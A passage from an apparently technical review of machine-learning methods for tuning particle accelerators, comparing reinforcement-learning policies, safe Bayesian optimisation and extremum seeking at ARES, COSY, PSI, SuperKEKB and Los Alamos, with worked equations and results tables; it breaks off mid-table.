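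Kaiser and colleagues ran both methods on 300 simulated trials, each with its own target, incoming beam and misalignments. They then tested 22 of the targets at ARES on nine days over an 82-day period, running one method directly after the other. Bayesian optimisation began every trial with no previous data. A trial counted as successful if the error fell below 40 micrometres, twice the screen's accuracy.

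Before each day's trials on the machine, an automatic procedure brought the incoming beam close to the centres of the quadrupoles. In the simplified example, this makes x₀ equal to m, so that changing q no longer moves the beam. The alignment removed part of the problem created by the incomplete view of the beam. Kaiser and colleagues needed it because the beam could otherwise go out of view during Bayesian optimisation, and they ran the simulations with and without it to measure its effect.

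Each pair in the table gives the figure for the policy first, then the figure for Bayesian optimisation. The step counts are medians over successful trials only.

| Conditions | Median final error (µm) | Successful trials (%) | Steps to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unlimited screen, no alignment | 4 / 45 | 92 / 43 | 7 / 40 |
| Simulation, real screen size, no alignment | 4 / 38 | 93 / 53 | 7 / 44 |
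| Simulation, real screen size, aligned | 4 / 23 | 95 / 85 | 6 / 33 |
| Real machine, aligned | 24 / 44 | 55 / 45 | 12 / 45 |

The policy's clearest advantage on the machine was speed. Twelve steps take 2 to 4 minutes, and 45 take 7 to 15 minutes. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain. It produced a better beam than Bayesian optimisation in 13 of the 22 trials, but if the two methods were equally good, it would still win at least that many about a quarter of the time. The policy reached the target in 12 trials with a limit of 50 steps, and Bayesian optimisation reached it in 10 with a limit of 75.

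Kaiser and colleagues say that Bayesian optimisation performed almost identically in simulation and on the machine, while the policy did worse on the machine. This is true when the machine results are compared with the first row, but the third row is a closer match because the beam on the machine had been aligned. Compared with the third row, both methods' success rates were 40 percentage points lower on the machine. Some of that drop is probably due to the shorter runs on the machine, since both methods had 150 steps in simulation. The screen's accuracy also limits how small an error could be measured in the real trials.

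A larger test shows that a simulated score can be a poor guide to performance on the real machine. Kaiser trained three policies that differed only in the random numbers used during training and tested them at ARES on 200 trials, with 30 steps for each. They succeeded in 92, 91 and 89 per cent of trials in simulation, but only 66, 61 and 45 per cent on the machine. The policy with the smallest median error in simulation had the largest at ARES, so a laboratory that chose by simulated accuracy would have picked the worst of the three. Kaiser considers the differences marginal because the results of individual trials vary so widely. Chance still seems unlikely to explain a gap of 21 percentage points over 200 trials, although the machine's condition may have changed between tests.

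Kaiser also compared the three policies with two expert operators on a single target. The policies settled in 1.1 minutes on average and the operators in 18, but the operators' median final error was smaller, at 39 micrometres compared with 60 for the policies. The operators spent much of their time on fine adjustments at the end.

### When the beam leaves the screen

The camera covers an area of about 8 by 5 millimetres. If the beam leaves that area, the software still fits a curve to the image and reports four numbers, but they are meaningless.

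The policy usually brought the beam back within a few steps, although its training had never included a false reading. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the policy could make a reasonable guess from the magnet settings, which it still received correctly.

Bayesian optimisation learns only from its own trials, so it learns from the false readings too. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, an earlier version of the study, Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023) describe how some of these readings looked falsely good and drew the search towards settings that put the beam off the screen. The monitors at AWAKE caused a similar problem by reading zero when the beam was lost. To correct this at ARES, the team applied a fixed penalty when the beam was off the screen and a fixed bonus when it was on. The penalty discourages off-screen settings, but because it is the same for all of them, it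 doesn't show which changes would bring the beam back. The search then takes many arbitrary steps until it finds the beam by luck.

Bayesian optimisation did better where the policy's training no longer matched the machine. The policy works with focusing strengths and steering angles, which the control system converts into currents using the beam's energy. If the assumed energy is far off, the policy may become less accurate or fail. This form of Bayesian optimisation assumes nothing about how a setting affects the beam, so a wrong conversion makes little difference. It also needs no simulation and much less development, so it suits a new machine or a task that will come up only a few times. To avoid most of the development, Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler (2025), in *Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language*, had language models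 tune part of an accelerator from a written request.

Data from earlier runs can make Bayesian optimisation faster, but drift limits the benefit. In simulations with 100 old measurements, it converged sooner when the old conditions resembled the new ones. With less similar data, it started well but settled on suboptimal values. The search also changes the magnet settings back and forth, which sometimes caused glitches in the power supplies and made hysteresis worse. When the optimiser returned to the best settings it had found, the error differed from the original reading by a median of 11 micrometres and a maximum of 42.

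The 82 days of trials covered a range of drift between runs. Kaiser and colleagues left to later work the question of whether either method could hold a beam steady as it drifted. They also did not disable a magnet during a trial, so the comparison provides evidence only about camera faults.

### From simulation to the injection line at COSY

COSY is a storage ring at Jülich in Germany. A smaller accelerator, a cyclotron, supplies it with ions through a 94-metre line. The cyclotron's magnetic field drifts, which changes the beam entering the line, and sometimes the beam splits into several clusters. Staff could measure the incoming beam, but a precise enough measurement takes so long that they usually treat the beam as unknown and adjust the magnets by hand.

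In *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Awal, Hetzel and colleagues trained a policy to set the last 11 magnets of the line (four quadrupoles and seven steering magnets). As at ARES, the aim was to match four numbers from a camera image to an operator's target. Unlike the ARES policy, this one also received its last seven observations. During training, they randomised the incoming beam, the number of clusters, errors in the magnets' strength and offsets in their readings, and added noise to every measurement.

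In early experiments, the policy scored well by losing some or even most of the beam and shaping the remainder to fit the target. Awal and colleagues stopped this by multiplying the score for accuracy by a measure of how far the simulated particles travelled along the line. The simulation can follow every particle, but the policy's inputs include no reading of beam loss, so on the real line its tendency to avoid losses came entirely from training. The other safeguards limited the magnets to 70 per cent of their maximum current and to changes of at most 15 per cent in a step.

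In live runs of 16 six-second steps, the policy placed the beam an average of 0.19 millimetres from its target position without losing any of the beam. The average error in width was 0.7 millimetres, which is large for targets between 2 and 5 millimetres. The widths were hard to measure because the beam's short bursts did not match the camera's timing. In a simpler test with only the steering magnets, a human operator was about as accurate but took around an hour, compared with 17 minutes for the policy.

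These tests measured the beam on the screen, not how much of it the ring captured. Capture also depends on the angle at which the beam arrives, which Awal and colleagues left out because the line's instruments could not measure it. A policy can therefore match the requested image exactly and still inject the beam badly.

### A controller that stayed in simulation

In *Autonomous Control of a Particle Accelerator using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pang, Thulasidasan and Rybarcyk (2020) trained controllers on a detailed simulation of an 800 MeV proton linac but did not move them to a real machine. The controllers adjusted the strength and timing of the accelerating fields in the linac's first three sections, aiming to get 85 per cent of the beam through. They received the beam current and the power of the lost particles at five points, along with their own settings.

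With three settings to adjust, the controller succeeded from every random starting point tested. With five, it succeeded from only 21 per cent of 200 random starts and got stuck on the rest. Training raised the success rate to 83 per cent for a controller that always started from the same point. Pang and colleagues describe varying the starting settings but not the simulated machine, so these figures do not measure how well the controller would work with an incoming beam that was absent from its training.

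They also found that current and loss readings could be misleading. Settings that looked best for one section sometimes produced a beam that the next section could not handle. The beam's profile would have revealed the problem, but operators cannot measure it there without intercepting the beam.

### Memory, wider training and more instruments

Awal and colleagues tested some of the remedies by removing one part of their design at a time and giving each version five positioning tasks. Removing domain randomisation increased the error most. Removing the history of observations also increased it noticeably, as did training without measurement noise. The ranking is tentative, because the three ARES policies show how much policies of identical design can differ by chance.

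Memory helps only if the earlier moves revealed something about the hidden quantity and that quantity hasn't changed since. Seven observations at COSY cover about 42 seconds, which is long enough to learn how the beam responds today but too short to detect a drift over several hours. The controller also has to disturb the beam to learn about it. In the simplified example, it could identify the high magnet only by changing q, and on a high-power machine the same move could push the beam into the pipe.

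Wider randomisation relies on a condition that Awal and colleagues write as ρ_live ∈ P, meaning that the properties of the real line (ρ_live) fall within the range used in the simulations (P). If so, the real machine is one more variant of the simulated machines the policy trained on. Nobody can check this directly, because the method is meant for lines whose properties are partly unknown. Widening the range also cannot add an effect that the simulation leaves out, such as hysteresis. And a policy without memory has to compromise more in its first moves as the range of possible machines grows.

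Another instrument can distinguish the two cases directly. In the example, a monitor in front of the quadrupole would read 1 millimetre if the beam were high and zero if the magnet were. Such measurements can be difficult in practice, as the slow measurement at COSY and the missing profile at Los Alamos show. The automatic alignment at ARES is an easier alternative, because it reduces the effect of the unknown quantity without measuring it. In simulation, it raised the success rate of Bayesian optimisation from 53 to 85 per cent. The policy, which had already trained on misaligned beams, gained only two percentage points.

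### Inferring what no instrument measures

Software can also estimate a hidden quantity from the available readings, for example by adjusting a simulation's unknown values until its readings match the machine's. A simulation that engineers keep matched to a particular machine in this way is called a *digital twin*. Cheetah suits this fitting because it can calculate how each reading would change with each unknown value, and Kaiser demonstrates this use. The randomised simulations used in training were not digital twins, because they represented many possible machines rather than one in particular. A fit cannot recover information that the readings lack. In the simplified example, the high beam and the high magnet both match the first image perfectly, so the twin needs images at several values of q.

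A *virtual diagnostic* uses a learned model to predict the missing measurement directly, without the fitting. Kaiser developed virtual diagnostics for the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, using neural networks to predict the electric current along a bunch and how the electrons' energy varies with their position in it. Such predictions could be more useful to a policy than the raw readings.

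Learned models can be fast and accurate. One of Kaiser's networks predicts how the electrons' mutual repulsion changes the beam inside a quadrupole. It takes 426 microseconds, compared with 4.12 seconds for a conventional simulation, and it removed between 77 and 93 per cent of the average error that Cheetah makes by ignoring the effect. But that test varied only the beam's energy. Kaiser warns that neural networks can deviate significantly from the truth where training data are sparse. A network returns a number for any input, and the number doesn't show whether the training data support it.

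Software can compare readings with the training data and raise a warning when they are unfamiliar. It is harder to detect a change in something the model does not receive as an input. Suppose that a virtual diagnostic learns to estimate x₀ from the beam's height on the screen, using data from months when the magnet was centred. At q = 0.5 it learns, correctly, that x₀ is twice the height on the screen. Then the magnet shifts up by 1 millimetre. A beam entering at zero now appears at 0.5 millimetres, and the diagnostic reports x₀ = 1 millimetre. Comparing the reading with the training data would not reveal the error, because the beam appeared at 0.5 millimetres many times during training.

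A model that reports its own uncertainty would not help here. For a Gaussian process, the uncertainty at a new input z is

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

The function k measures how similar two inputs are. The vector k(z) compares z with each training input, the matrix K compares the training inputs with one another, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I here is the identity matrix. Once the model has been fitted, the result depends only on how close z is to earlier inputs, so a reading similar to earlier ones gives a small uncertainty even if the magnet has moved.

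A controller that relied on this estimate would respond to the high magnet as if the beam were high. It would raise q to 1 without steering and miss the target by a millimetre, twice the error of the compromise that ignores the hidden state. At ARES, the next image would show the mistake. At Los Alamos, a virtual diagnostic would predict the beam's profile because operators cannot measure it while the beam is in use. They could therefore notice a wrong prediction only through its effects, such as a rise in beam loss further along.

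## Searching for better settings without crossing loss limits: the Paul Scherrer Institute

The optimisers at ARES could lose the beam without harming the machine, but an optimiser at the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) could not. HIPA, at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Villigen, Switzerland, produces a continuous 590 MeV proton beam with an average power of 1.3 megawatts. Its protection system stops the beam if the reading from any one loss monitor exceeds its limit. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) tested an optimiser on HIPA and on SwissFEL, PSI's X-ray laser. The optimiser predicts the losses at a new setting before trying it.

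Their method is *safe Bayesian optimisation*, which has to respect the limits at every trial. Most other optimisers that handle constraints may break the limits during the search, as long as the final setting respects them. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known safe optimisation algorithm, in 2015. Engineers have also applied it to robots, where an unsafe trial can destroy the system (*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*).

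### Predicting the loss at an untried setting

For every setting it might try, the optimiser needs a prediction of the loss and an estimate of how far off that prediction could be. A *Gaussian process* provides both. It treats the losses at any group of settings as correlated random quantities with a joint normal distribution, so a reading at one setting also gives information about its neighbours. The *kernel* k(x, x′) is the assumed correlation between settings x and x′. Kirschner and colleagues used a Matérn kernel, which for a single magnet is

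k(x, x′) = (1 + s + s²/3) e⁻ˢ, where s = √5 |x − x′| / ℓ

It equals 1 when the two settings are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *length scale* ℓ determines how quickly it falls, so choosing a long one means assuming that losses change slowly. At PSI, each magnet's permitted range ran from 0 to 1, and ℓ was 0.2.

After some trials with readings y, the predicted mean at x is

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

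The variance σ²(x) comes from the earlier formula for a virtual diagnostic's uncertainty, with x in place of z and the other symbols keeping their meanings. The mean μ is a weighted sum of past readings, with weights that depend on how strongly each past setting correlates with x. Far from all past trials, μ returns to 0 and σ to 1.

Kirschner and colleagues scaled the readings so that these default values count as unsafe. Each loss signal became

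g(x) = (signal − limit) / limit

which is −1 when there is no loss and 0 at the limit. The model therefore starts by predicting that every untried setting is right at the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.

### Accepting one setting and refusing another

The optimiser compares the limit with a cautious estimate of the loss, called the upper confidence bound:

u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

A larger β makes the estimate more cautious. With several loss signals, each has its own model, and a setting belongs to the *safe set* only if the bound for every signal is at or below −τ:

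S = {x : uᵢ(x) ≤ −τ for every signal i}

The margin τ keeps the search a little below the limit. The recommended values at PSI were β = 1 and τ = 0.1.

This example uses PSI's kernel and these values, but with invented readings and no noise. A single magnet is set to 0.50, where the loss is 40 per cent of its limit, so g = −0.6. The optimiser's candidate settings are 0.55 and 0.60.

| Candidate | Mean μ | Uncertainty σ | Upper bound u | Decision |
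|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.57 | 0.31 | −0.26 | Accept |
| 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 | Refuse |
| 0.60, after a reading of −0.55 at 0.55 | −0.46 | 0.19 | −0.27 | Accept |

The predicted loss at 0.60 is well below the limit, and the optimiser rejects that setting only because the prediction is too uncertain. After the trial at 0.55, the predicted loss at 0.60 rises slightly, but its uncertainty falls by two-thirds, so the setting becomes acceptable. The optimiser expands the safe set in this way, by measuring near its edge.

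With β = 1, the optimiser accepts the move to 0.55, which would have about a 3 per cent chance of crossing the limit even if the model's assumptions were exactly right, compared with 19 per cent for the rejected move to 0.60. With β = 2, the bound at 0.55 would be +0.05, so the optimiser would reject that move too.

### Choosing the next trial among many magnets

A separate Gaussian process models the objective, which is the quantity that the operators want to improve. The optimiser looks for the setting with the highest upper bound on the objective, which favours settings that are either promising or poorly known. If that setting is in the safe set, the optimiser tries it. Otherwise, it chooses between the best setting in the safe set and the safe setting closest to the one it first picked. If the loss at the closest setting is more uncertain than the objective at the best safe setting,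 the optimiser tries the closest setting, which may expand the safe set. If not, it tries the best safe setting.

The original SafeOpt checks every point on a grid, which works for one magnet but becomes impractical with many. Ten values for each of 16 magnets would give 10¹⁶ combinations. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues avoided this with LineBO, which searches along one straight line at a time (*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, 2019). Moving along a line changes all the magnet settings in fixed proportions, so the software has only one number to choose. The 2022 version checks 300 points on each line.

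To choose the direction of the line, the main version at PSI first makes two trials per magnet close to the best known setting. It draws a line from the old best setting to the new one, makes ten trials along it and starts again. With 16 magnets, one cycle takes 42 trials. All the readings go into the same models, so readings from one line also help the search along the next. *BOIDS* (2024) criticises LineBO as uncompetitive with newer methods when there are many parameters and suggests that its random choice of directions may be one cause, though PSI's main version does not choose directions at random.

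The 2022 version also limits the size of each move, because the accelerator's own feedback systems may fail to keep up with larger changes. Each trial must lie within 0.1 of the current best setting, measured as a straight-line distance across all the scaled magnet ranges. At HIPA, where each range was 4 amperes wide, one magnet alone could move 0.4 amperes from its best value, or all 16 could move 0.1 amperes each. Limits elsewhere can be much tighter. On a proton linac at Los Alamos, safety guidelines allowed an optimiser to change the phase of an accelerating field by only 0.05 degrees per step, according to *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026).

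### SwissFEL: keeping the light above a minimum

SwissFEL accelerates electrons to 6 GeV and sends them through undulators, rows of permanent magnets that make them emit X-rays. Lost electrons can gradually demagnetise these magnets. But in 2019 the optimiser had no access to the loss monitors, so Kirschner and colleagues instead required a minimum energy for each X-ray pulse. This constraint protects X-ray users' experiments but does not protect the machine.

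*Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, by Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues, describes an optimiser that adjusted 24 target positions for the beam, each by up to 80 micrometres either way. A feedback system steered the beam to these positions. In one run the optimiser also adjusted five quadrupoles and 11 undulator gaps, for a total of 40 parameters. The software ran one or two trials per second, waited for the feedback to settle and paused if the signal disappeared.

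Starting from a deliberately poor setting, LineBO without the constraint produced stronger pulses than either adjusting each parameter in turn or using Nelder–Mead, a standard optimiser that moves a small cluster of trial points towards better values. The run with 40 parameters reached good values in about 800 steps, or 15 minutes. The safe version kept the pulse energy above the minimum and found a better final setting than the unconstrained one, because it used no trials on settings that gave very weak light. There were only a few runs of each method.

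By 2022, the optimiser could read 16 loss monitors at SwissFEL, and Kirschner and colleagues combined their readings into a single constraint. (Their paper gives the number of adjustable beam positions as 10 in the text and 24 in a figure caption.) The monitors recorded no losses during the runs, so the runs never tested the constraint. Without the step limit, the light often became weaker during the search, which would disturb anyone using it at the time. The final pulse energy was similar with and without the limit.

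### HIPA: 224 signals and four interrupted runs

The experiment at HIPA properly tested the loss constraints. The optimiser adjusted quadrupoles in the beam line that carries 870 keV protons to Injector 2, the first of two cyclotrons, which accelerate particles along a widening spiral. Errors in this beam line can cause losses throughout the rest of the machine. The optimiser tried to minimise a weighted sum of about 60 loss-related signals. The constraints came from 224 signals that can interrupt the beam, mostly beam-loss readings and the currents and temperatures of collimators.

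Kirschner and colleagues began at 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the normal current, with five quadrupoles and a deliberately poor starting point. They then ran all 16 quadrupoles at about 1,930 microamperes, starting from the operators' normal setting. They compared their method with Nelder–Mead, Bayesian optimisation without constraints, and CMA-ES, which samples settings from a distribution and adjusts that distribution towards the best ones.

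| Beam current | Method | Limits exceeded or beam interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 µA | Nelder–Mead | Exceeded at steps 2 to 4, interrupted at step 12 |
| 100 µA | Bayesian optimisation, no constraints | Interrupted at step 19 |
| 100 µA | CMA-ES | Exceeded at step 12, no interruption |
| 100 µA | Safe versions | None reported |
| 1,930 µA | CMA-ES | Interrupted, ending the run after 50 steps |
| 1,930 µA | Safe version, one magnet at a time | Interrupted, ending the run after 110 steps |
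| 1,930 µA | Safe version, along estimated best direction | No interruption in two runs |

At the low current, the safe versions and CMA-ES reduced the losses to a similar level. The main safe version (last row) reached that level fastest. Kirschner and colleagues report that its losses were equal to or lower than those achieved by human operators.

There is little evidence that the method avoids interruptions at full current. A version with a 50% chance of interrupting the beam in each run would still complete two runs in a row a quarter of the time. The paper's abstract describes tuning up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints, but the run with 16 quadrupoles modelled only the largest of the 224 signals at each setting and had no safety margin.

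This shortcut may be why the other safe version was interrupted. Suppose that moving a magnet lowers the loss at one monitor and raises it at another. Each loss changes smoothly, but the larger of the two falls until the curves cross and then suddenly starts to rise. A model that expects a smooth curve will predict that the fall continues. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that the cause was either this or noise in a signal already close to its limit. They can't tell which, because the protection system stopped the beam before the software recorded the reading.

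With 224 separate models, each step took about 1.5 seconds to compute, compared with a hundredth of a second without constraints. But small steps saved time because the beam settled sooner after each change. The version without a step limit took about one and a half times as long to finish.

People could follow the search as it happened because the optimiser moves along a line, which lets the software plot the predicted losses, the measurements and the safe set on an ordinary graph. If an expert thought the safe set was too large, the operators could shorten the length scale or increase the margin.

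### Warning limits, trip limits and the 2025 cyclotron study

Many of HIPA's signals have two thresholds. The control system gives a warning at the lower one, and the machine protection system stops the beam at the upper one. Kirschner and colleagues used the warning threshold as the optimiser's limit wherever one existed. CMA-ES exceeded a limit at step 12 without stopping the beam because the signal had reached the lower threshold but not the upper.

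The warning limit is a soft limit: the optimiser rejects settings with a high predicted loss, but nothing in it prevents a violation if the prediction is wrong. The trip limit acts on the measured signal, so it works even when the prediction is wrong, provided that the monitor works and the beam stops in time. A soft limit can also be set low enough to reduce slow damage, such as the demagnetisation of SwissFEL's undulators, whereas a trip limit has to be high enough to allow normal operation.

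A later experiment at HIPA relied on interlocks far more than on predictions. In *Development and Experimental Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Methodology*, Haj Tahar, Bocchio and colleagues report 12 days of tests in 2025 on Injector 2, the cyclotron fed by the beam line in the earlier study. Transmutex, a company that wants to drive a nuclear reactor with a proton beam, led the work with PSI. The controller was a reinforcement-learning policy, with Bayesian optimisation only as a backup. It adjusted 12 trim coils, the current in the main coils and the voltage of one accelerating resonator to match the beam's timing at eight probes to a reference while keeping losses low.

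The team trained the policy at 20 microamperes. At the cyclotron's final energy of 72 MeV, this gives a beam power of about 1.4 kilowatts, roughly a hundredth of the power at the reference current. The reward included a large penalty for triggering interlocks, so the policy learned partly by triggering them.

The researchers added a software interlock alongside HIPA's own protection. It triggered if a timing signal became invalid, if losses exceeded a threshold or if the extracted current deviated from its nominal value by more than 20 per cent. When it triggered, the software returned to a slightly altered version of the best settings so far. If it triggered again within 15 seconds, the software suspended the policy until the current had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

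The team trained the policy for five configurations, which differed in how many turns the protons made before leaving the cyclotron. They considered training converged once the policy consistently solved each episode in fewer than ten steps.

| Turns | Training steps | Time | Interlocks before convergence | Interlocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 535 | About 4 h | 18 | 3 |
| 73 | 291 | 2 h 20 min | 12 | 0 |
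| 74 | 1,117 | 5 h 50 min | 48 | 3 |
| 89 | 114 | 52 min | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 217 | 2 h 3 min | 3 | 1 |

In total, there were 81 interlocks in 2,274 training steps, or about one every 28 steps. The counts do not distinguish software interlocks from trips of HIPA's own protection system. Haj Tahar and colleagues write that interlocks disappeared after convergence at 72 turns, but their table lists three. They left trained policies in control overnight and scheduled a full day at higher current for the end of the campaign.

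Training a policy first on a learned model of the cyclotron, built from more than 60 days of past data, sped up training at 73 turns. But at 89 turns, the policy trained this way fluctuated widely and did worse than one trained from scratch, apparently because the model no longer matched the machine.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

If SafeOpt's assumptions hold, the chance that at least one trial in the whole search crosses a limit is provably at most δ, a small number the user chooses. The assumptions are that the search starts from a safe setting, the losses are as smooth as specified in the model, the noise stays within known bounds and the machine responds in the same way throughout.

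An accelerator in normal operation already has a safe setting from which to start the search, but it may not have one after a shutdown or a change of hardware. The starting point also limits where the search can go, because the optimiser cannot cross an unsafe region to reach a better setting. LineBO is restricted further because it searches along straight lines. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of a U-shaped safe region, in which a straight line from one arm to the other passes through unsafe settings. SafeOpt can follow the bend, while LineBO may get stuck. The researchers expect this to matter little in practice if losses are low near the best setting.

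The optimiser's starting settings are also known to be safe only with respect to the signals it reads. For example, after the 2013 accident at J-PARC, the test pulse arrived where it should even though the target was already damaged.

The smoothness assumption is harder to check. In the worked example, changing the length scale from 0.2 to 0.5 without any new measurement lowers the first upper bound at 0.60 from +0.06 to −0.33, so the optimiser accepts the setting it had refused. On a real machine, losses could rise abruptly when the edge of the beam reaches a collimator. In a simulation by Kirschner and colleagues, too long a length scale leads to an unsafe trial. They advise using a shorter one and going back to an earlier safe setting if the safe set disappears, and they warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves unexpectedly.

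The guarantee also requires a particular value of β, which is much larger than the one used at PSI. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a form that software can calculate:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the model, and I and K are the matrices defined earlier. B is an upper limit on the function's *norm*, which grows with both the size and the roughness of the function. In the worked example, with a single reading of −0.6, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, B must be at least about 0.6, which makes β at least 4.9. With that β and only one reading, the optimiser would not move the magnet even a hundredth of its range.

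This is why researchers usually choose a smaller β by rule of thumb, but the safety guarantee then no longer holds. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants, including the 2019 LineBO work, that did otherwise. In one of their simulations with β = 2, SafeOpt made at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. This shows that the usual choice can fail even when the kernel is correct. It is not an estimate of the failure rate at an accelerator, because the test function was rough and the safety threshold was close to the function's average value.

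Even with the proper formula, B is still unknown. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that the search can be unsafe if B is too low and becomes overcautious if B is too high. PACSBO estimates the norm from the data as they arrive, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) gives a safety proof for a method of this kind. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Fiedler and colleagues, argues that methods that need a known limit on the norm cannot currently be made safe in practice.

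To solve this, Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm with a limit on how steeply the loss can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. Suppose engineers know that the scaled loss cannot rise at a rate of more than 4 per full range of a magnet. Ignoring noise, a reading of −0.6 then means that the loss a tenth of the range away is at most −0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = −0.2, whatever the curve's shape in between. Engineers can relate this limit to the physics of the machine more easily than a norm. They still have to know it in advance, because estimating it from trials would require those trials to be safe already.

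At an accelerator, noise can trip an interlock even when the predicted loss is within the limit, because the optimiser usually averages several readings and predicts the average loss, while an interlock can respond to a single reading. Suppose the average is −0.1, the limit is 0, and individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each reading then has about a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent readings exceeds it is about 90 per cent. The margin τ is meant to cover this variation, so it should depend on the noise in single readings. It would need to be wider still if there were occasional large spikes that would be almost impossible under a normal distribution.

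The model also assumes that an hour-old reading is as informative as a new one. As with the virtual diagnostic, drift does not raise the calculated uncertainty, so a setting that has become unsafe can stay in the safe set. At HIPA, feedback systems continuously corrected the beam's current and position, which made the assumption more reasonable. Other methods give old readings less weight or include time in the model.

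### Small search regions at SuperKEKB

A later project at the SuperKEKB collider in Japan did not need to predict a safe set. Electrons and positrons circulate there in separate rings, and operators have to keep adding particles to both. Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, used Bayesian optimisation to increase the share of injected particles that stay in the ring. A bad setting can raise the radiation near the particle detector enough that a monitor aborts the beam.

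Their tool adjusts three parameters of the incoming beam within a small region around the current setting. The region's size is based on operators' experience that sudden losses do not occur so close to a stable setting. After 40 trials, which take 27 to 40 minutes, the software centres a new region on the best setting and repeats the search. It divides each move into steps of at most 0.0015 millimetres or milliradians. It also favours nearby settings when choosing the next trial, which saved two to five minutes per search.

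Kato and Mitsuka tested the tool on 12 days in November and December 2024, while the collider was taking data, and there were no beam aborts. With only 12 days of tests, the chance of an abort on a given day could still be as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On six of the days, the improvement was larger than normal fluctuations could explain. On 25 December, the share of positrons that stayed in the ring rose from 54.5 to 68.4 per cent, which helped the collider set a record for its collision rate.

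This approach still assumes smoothness, but the assumption comes from the operators instead of a kernel. It also requires the machine to stay steady, but only during each search. The best settings at SuperKEKB change unpredictably within a few hours, so old settings often work poorly when reused. The tool started each search without data from previous days.

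## Control while the machine drifts: Los Alamos and the Advanced Light Source

The SuperKEKB tool coped with drift by discarding its data after every search. A trained network cannot do this, because it relies entirely on old data. Few machine-learning models have stayed in long-term use at accelerators. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to drift.

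The control system records some causes of drift, such as when operators change the beam's energy or power, or switch to another kind of ion for the next experiment. A model that receives these settings as inputs can allow for them, provided that they stay close to those in its training data. Other causes go unrecorded: the plasma in an ion source changes as the source runs down, capacitors in high-voltage supplies wear out, components warm up, and staff replace equipment during a shutdown. Hysteresis in the magnets also contributes. At SPEAR3, an electron ring in California, the beam's path often needed correcting again. Investigators found that the changes most closely matched readings from an air-temperature sensor, which suggested that the injector and ring were expanding and contracting.

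Rajput and colleagues distinguish *data drift*, a change in the inputs a model receives, from *concept drift*, a change in how those inputs relate to the correct output. The shifted magnet in the ARES example caused concept drift, although the readings looked familiar.

### Finding a slope by shaking the magnets

The 800 MeV proton linac at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center (LANSCE) is one kilometre long, and its beam power reaches 800 kilowatts. Because its components drift, it needs weeks of tuning every year and hundreds of hours more during operation. In *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators* (2023), Williams, Scheinker and colleagues tested a method there that needs no model of the machine and no earlier data.

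*Extremum seeking* adds a small oscillation to each setting and measures the response of the quantity to be minimized, such as the amount of beam lost. Suppose a magnet setting, θ, swings by 0.1 either side of 1. If the quantity is 0.81 at the top of the swing and 1.21 at the bottom, its slope is (0.81 − 1.21)/0.2 = −2, so raising the setting will reduce it. The software does not need the formula for the quantity, which in this example is (θ − 2)².

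With several magnets, each setting oscillates at its own frequency:

θᵢ(t) = θ̂ᵢ(t) + a sin(ωᵢt)

Here θ̂ᵢ is the centre of the swing and a is its size. For small a, the measured cost is roughly

J(θ̂) + Σⱼ (∂J/∂θⱼ) a sin(ωⱼt)

The software multiplies this by (2/a) sin(ωᵢt) and averages over time. The constant term averages to zero, and so do the terms from the other magnets, because their frequencies differ. In the remaining term, 2 sin²(ωᵢt) averages to 1, which leaves the slope for magnet i. Two running averages do this continuously:

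dη_J/dt = −ω_f (η_J − J)

dG_J/dt = −ω_f (G_J − (J − η_J) M)

M is the list of multipliers (2/a) sin(ωᵢt), η_J is the average cost, and G_J is the estimated gradient, the list of slopes. The constant ω_f determines how fast old readings lose their influence. Ordinary extremum seeking then moves the settings in the direction that should lower the cost, following dθ̂/dt = −kω_f G_J, where k sets the speed.

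### Turning an update away from the limit

A *control barrier function* h(θ) measures how far a setting is from being unsafe. It is positive in the safe region, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If at least 80 per cent of the beam must survive, for example, h can be the surviving fraction minus 0.80. The controller must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −ch

Because the constant c is positive, the margin can shrink, but the limit on how fast it shrinks falls as the margin gets smaller. Even if it always shrinks at that limit, h(t) = h(0)e⁻ᶜᵗ, which never reaches zero.

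A filter enforces the rule by adding the smallest correction v that makes the proposed update −∇J acceptable:

minimise |v|² subject to ∇h · (−∇J + v) ≥ −ch

The solution is

v = (∇h/|∇h|²) max(∇h · ∇J − ch, 0)

If the update already satisfies the rule, the maximum is zero and the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter removes part of the movement towards the limit. In an example with two magnets, the proposed update is (3, 1), only the first magnet affects safety, ∇h = (−1, 0), and c = 1.

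| Margin h | Update after the filter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
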